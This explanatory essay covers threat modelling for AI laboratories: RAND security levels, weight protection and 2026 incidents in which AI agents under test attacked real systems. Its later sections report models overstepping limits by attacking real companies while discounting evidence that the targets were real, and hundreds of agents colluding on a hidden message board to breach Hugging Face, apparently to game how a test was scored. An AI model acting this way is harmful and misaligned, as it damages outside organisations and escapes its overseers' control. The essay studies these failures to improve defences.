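Ranking attacks by frequency would put those that SL5 is meant to stop last, because the leading states can each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but mount only a handful of the SL5 type. RAND gives two reasons to distrust the public record of such attacks. Most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

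Analysts can also underestimate an attack's likelihood by counting money the attacker has already spent. For example, a browser flaw may cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it for other operations can reuse it for very little. Comparing the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, still works here if the analyst counts only the cost of one more attack.

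How much to spend on the highest security levels remains unclear. RAND's experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the latter are right, a laboratory that pays for SL5 gets little protection, however harmful the theft would be. The severity of a loss justifies priority only if some control would make the loss less likely or less severe.

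RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, because the cost rises steeply. It makes an exception for an organisation that has to move up several levels within a few years. Some advanced measures take years to put in place, for instance because they change how data centres are built, so the organisation should start on them while it is still finishing the basic ones. Work against an improbable attack may therefore need to begin early, even if most of the money goes elsewhere.

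### Weight security in 2026

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed over months of work with leading laboratories and government partners, sets out controls for reaching that level as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It describes some of its requirements as significant departures from current practice.

Commentators place the laboratories well below that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) found that no company met SL3. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, which isn't meant to stop states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when access that Anthropic had given to a contractor let unauthorised people use its Mythos Preview model on the day of the model's limited release. They didn't reach the weights, but they got in by an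 ordinary route that a laboratory preoccupied with spies could neglect.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that same month because it had concluded that its new model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In August, OpenAI announced tighter control of access to its weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both companies are describing their own work, and neither account shows which RAND level the result would meet.

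Some governments have started to require developers to protect model weights. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). The US federal government's position is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

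In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The $50m disaster supports their argument, because a company has too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others. But a law requiring companies to protect their weights achieves little if nobody checks that they comply. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that a working system also needs a capable institution in charge, verification and penalties.

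### AI agents that reached outside systems

A ranking can't help with a threat that nobody has listed. In 2026 several AI agents under test attacked real organisations, and the laboratories' test plans had made little or no allowance for such attacks.

Anthropic first disclosed three incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies by mistake, and its September account adds a fourth. All four happened during tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

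In July the company thought the incidents were closer to operational mistakes than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

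In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replica really was a simulation. Even so, a laboratory can't rely on a model's own judgement to keep a badly isolated test harmless.

The other major case happened at OpenAI in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR's three researchers had good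 access but only six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the agents and decided the test didn't need to stop. One OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the attack took place within a week.

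### Counting the agent as a source of harm

Anthropic had judged the risk of its tests by what they contained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing inside it is real. That reasoning is sound if the danger comes from an outsider who wants to steal something, but not if it comes from the agent inside the test. The security effort that began in April had the same gap, because it missed the tests, especially those that partners ran.

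According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's controls were already meant to prevent unauthorised network activity by its models, so it had anticipated some version of the threat. But it hadn't expected the agents to coordinate with one another and find unknown flaws in the supporting software. It now warns other organisations against assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, and against judging weaknesses one at a time when an agent may combine them.

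A threat model that counted the agent as a source of harm would have answered the usual four questions differently.

| Question | If only outsiders can cause harm | If the agent can too |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | The laboratory's weights, data and computers | Also the partner's test environment, shared tools and every outside system the agent might reach |
| What can go wrong? | An intruder steals or damages something | The agent attacks a real system, or agents that should be separate work together |
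| What are we going to do about it? | Keep intruders out | Also check isolation before each run, state which targets are allowed, and agree in advance when to stop |
| Did we do a good job? | Test whether an intruder can get in | Also test whether the agent can get out |

The check before each run would probably have been enough for Anthropic, because it would have found the open connection. It might not have been enough for OpenAI, because the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. A rule requiring staff to stop a test whenever agents communicate without permission would have had a better chance of working, because it would have applied on 27 June.

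OpenAI might also have noticed a cause unrelated to security. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An agent given an impossible task can succeed only by illegitimate means. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable before they run it.

NIST's guide already listed sources of harm other than attackers in 2012, so the idea was not new, though such a table is easy to fill in after the event.

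A team can list a threat and still misjudge its likelihood, so it should estimate the likelihood over a year of testing rather than for a single run. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. A team that graded the likelihood for a single run would call it negligible, but at that rate the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 runs would be about 88% if the runs were independent. They weren't, because a single configuration error can expose many runs at once, so the 88% figure is only a rough guide.

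### Rules for an imperfect ranking

A team can guard against these failures and still rank most of its threats by the expected loss that each day of work removes. It can start by giving every system a baseline of controls, regardless of the ranking. For an ordinary business, these might be the five Cyber Essentials controls. A baseline for AI agents might be least privilege, no internet access unless the task needs it, and a log of every action. These controls offer some protection against unlisted threats because they limit what any intruder or agent can do. If the team faces watchful attackers, it should also spread its remaining effort across their possible routes.

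Part of the budget should go to guarding against rare events that would be impossible to recover from. Without conditions, anyone could claim this money by imagining a worse disaster. A reasonable test is whether the threat model's diagram shows a workable route to the harm, whether the organisation or other people could recover from it, and whether the proposed control would make a real difference.

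The shop, for example, has 15 of its 20 days left after restricting the assistant's access and adding a second login step. It could spend two of those days setting up an offline copy of its orders and customer records and practising how to restore them. It may never need the copy, but losing every record could close the business. A laboratory would have to set aside much more, since the theft of its model weights could harm people far outside the company.

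Isolation should also be tested routinely. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model itself look for ways out beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access. OpenAI recommends repeating such tests continuously, because several small changes that look unrelated to security can together open a gap.

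Both companies also recommend several layers of defence, but layers help only as far as they fail separately. Suppose each of two layers fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If one configuration mistake can also disable both, and happens once in 1,000 cases, the combined failure rate is

$$0.001+0.999\times 0.01^2\approx 0.0011$$

This rate is 11 times as high. Adding a third layer could lower it only to about 0.001 if the same mistake would disable that layer too, so the team would gain much more by finding and removing the shared weakness.

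Finally, the team has to revise the list of threats as well as their likelihoods. At each review, it can count how many incidents and near misses since the last review were not on the list. If 3 out of 10 were missing, the team should look for new threats rather than refine the likelihoods of listed ones, which would not have helped with those three. Near misses should include alerts that staff investigated before letting the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.
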